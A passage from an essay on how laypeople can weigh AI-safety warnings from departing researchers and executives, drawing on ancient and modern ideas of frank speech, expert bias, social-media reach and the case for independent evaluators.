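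Alexander's best argument is the one from dates, which is essentially Plutarch's test of steadiness. Someone who said the same thing when he had nothing to sell probably did not invent it as a sales pitch, though he may repeat it more often or more loudly now that it helps him. Alexander's first argument is weaker. He counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he left to give his warnings. Academics who read the same papers and hope for jobs or grants from the companies are also less independent than their affiliations suggest.

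The charge of showing off fits executives better than people who have left the companies. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report, includes a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Anthony Ha said that Coxon differed from the executives because he had sacrificed his career for his view. His colleague Kirsten Korosec thought that the companies might be showing off their models' abilities unintentionally, and that many of the people giving the warnings were truly worried.

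In the invented numbers, an executive who would gain from a warning either way might be only 1.5 times as likely to give it if he believed it than if he didn't. His warning would then raise the chance that he is sincere from 30% to 39%, compared with 91% for the researcher who made a sacrifice to speak. That makes his warning weak evidence, but it isn't a reason to think AI safe, since the chance of a catastrophe stays about where it was before he spoke.

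In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign against the AI industry, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave no evidence and that journalists seldom asked for any, a complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. Coxon's posts did contain very little evidence. Jones also says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A month later, according to The Business Times, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on some tests as a year before, partly because AI was helping to develop them. Readers can argue about how much METR's estimate proves without deciding whether Coxon was brave or Anthropic was advertising.

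### Frankness on social media

Laches could vouch for Socrates because he had stood near him in battle, whereas Coxon's readers saw seven posts on a screen. Hull (2018) argues in *The Banality of Cynicism* (*Foucault Studies*) that social media have made it almost impossible to recognise a frank speaker.

Hull starts from Plato's complaint that the Athenian assembly could not tell honest speakers from flatterers. Socrates offered an answer by the way he lived, and the Cynics went further by living entirely in public, in visible poverty, so that anyone could check whether they practised what they preached. Foucault suggested that this kind of proof became less important once scientific institutions could guarantee the truth of what their members said. Hull thinks this guarantee is failing, which gives people a reason to look again for speakers who show their honesty by how they live. He mentions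 manufactured disputes about climate science and vaccines, and drug companies whose contractors pay doctors to put their names on studies.

But Hull doubts that they can find them online. The Cynics' openness shocked people because it was rare, but now millions of people display their lives online every day. Frankness is also easy to fake. In June 2016, a friendly-looking American called Melvin Redick recommended a website that promised the hidden truth about Hillary Clinton, and both he and the site turned out to be fake. Finally, platforms like Facebook select what users see to keep them on the site, and users can't tell how the selection is made. Hull thinks this makes it very hard to distinguish frank speech from flattery.

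Outright invention is less of a danger with departing researchers than with Redick. Coxon had a real employer, and real colleagues replied to him under their own names. A harder problem is that readers cannot see how he lives or watch him answer questions. His exchange at Stanford with Rob Reich, who asked him about his OpenAI shares, came closer to what Galen recommended. Coxon admitted there that he was dodging a question, and his readers on X would not have discovered this.

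Attention on social media is a poor guide to courage. Fortune (2026) compares three resignation posts. Coxon's drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma drew about 1 million in two days. Fortune calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, which seems too strong, because Leike criticised one company's priorities and Coxon criticised the whole race. But Coxon had not obviously taken a proportionately greater risk than Leike, and Fortune attributes the difference in views largely to the public having become more willing to listen. If Thayer is right about who spread the posts, that helps explain their reach but has no bearing on whether Coxon meant them.

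### When the qualified people work for the companies

Certified expertise works best when the people who certify are independent of those who profit. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the research funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that anyone distorted the results, but a layman still has good reason to ask who funded the research.

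Goldman points out that a layperson has a harder time judging experts if nearly everyone in a field has the same bias. Asking a second expert does not help, and neither does asking who is well qualified, because the people who answer share the bias. Most people with experience of training the largest AI models got it at a handful of companies, since hardly anyone else can afford to train them. These companies also influence what other researchers read. If Gebru had quietly withdrawn her paper when Google objected to it, outside experts might never have seen it.

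A listener who knows that a field is biased still has to work out in which direction, and the researchers' credentials don't show that. Seymour and Marx think the companies gain by exaggerating the danger, while Coxon thinks their executives play it down in public. Both could be true of the same company, which might talk about extinction a decade from now but keep quiet about a faulty safety test last week.

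Courage can help a little here. A researcher who loses something significant by criticising her company gives a listener evidence about her interests, which is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. For a short time after leaving, she may also have both recent access and some independence, whereas most academics lack the access and most current employees lack the independence. She is therefore worth questioning closely, especially about things she saw, though none of this shows that she represents the experts who stayed or that her predictions are correct.

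Outside evaluators with full access to the companies' models would help more, because they could combine independence with up-to-date knowledge and report what they found without giving up their careers. They would have to be free to publish bad news, and the companies could not have any say in who paid or replaced them. Without these protections, listeners would again have to consider how brave the evaluators were.
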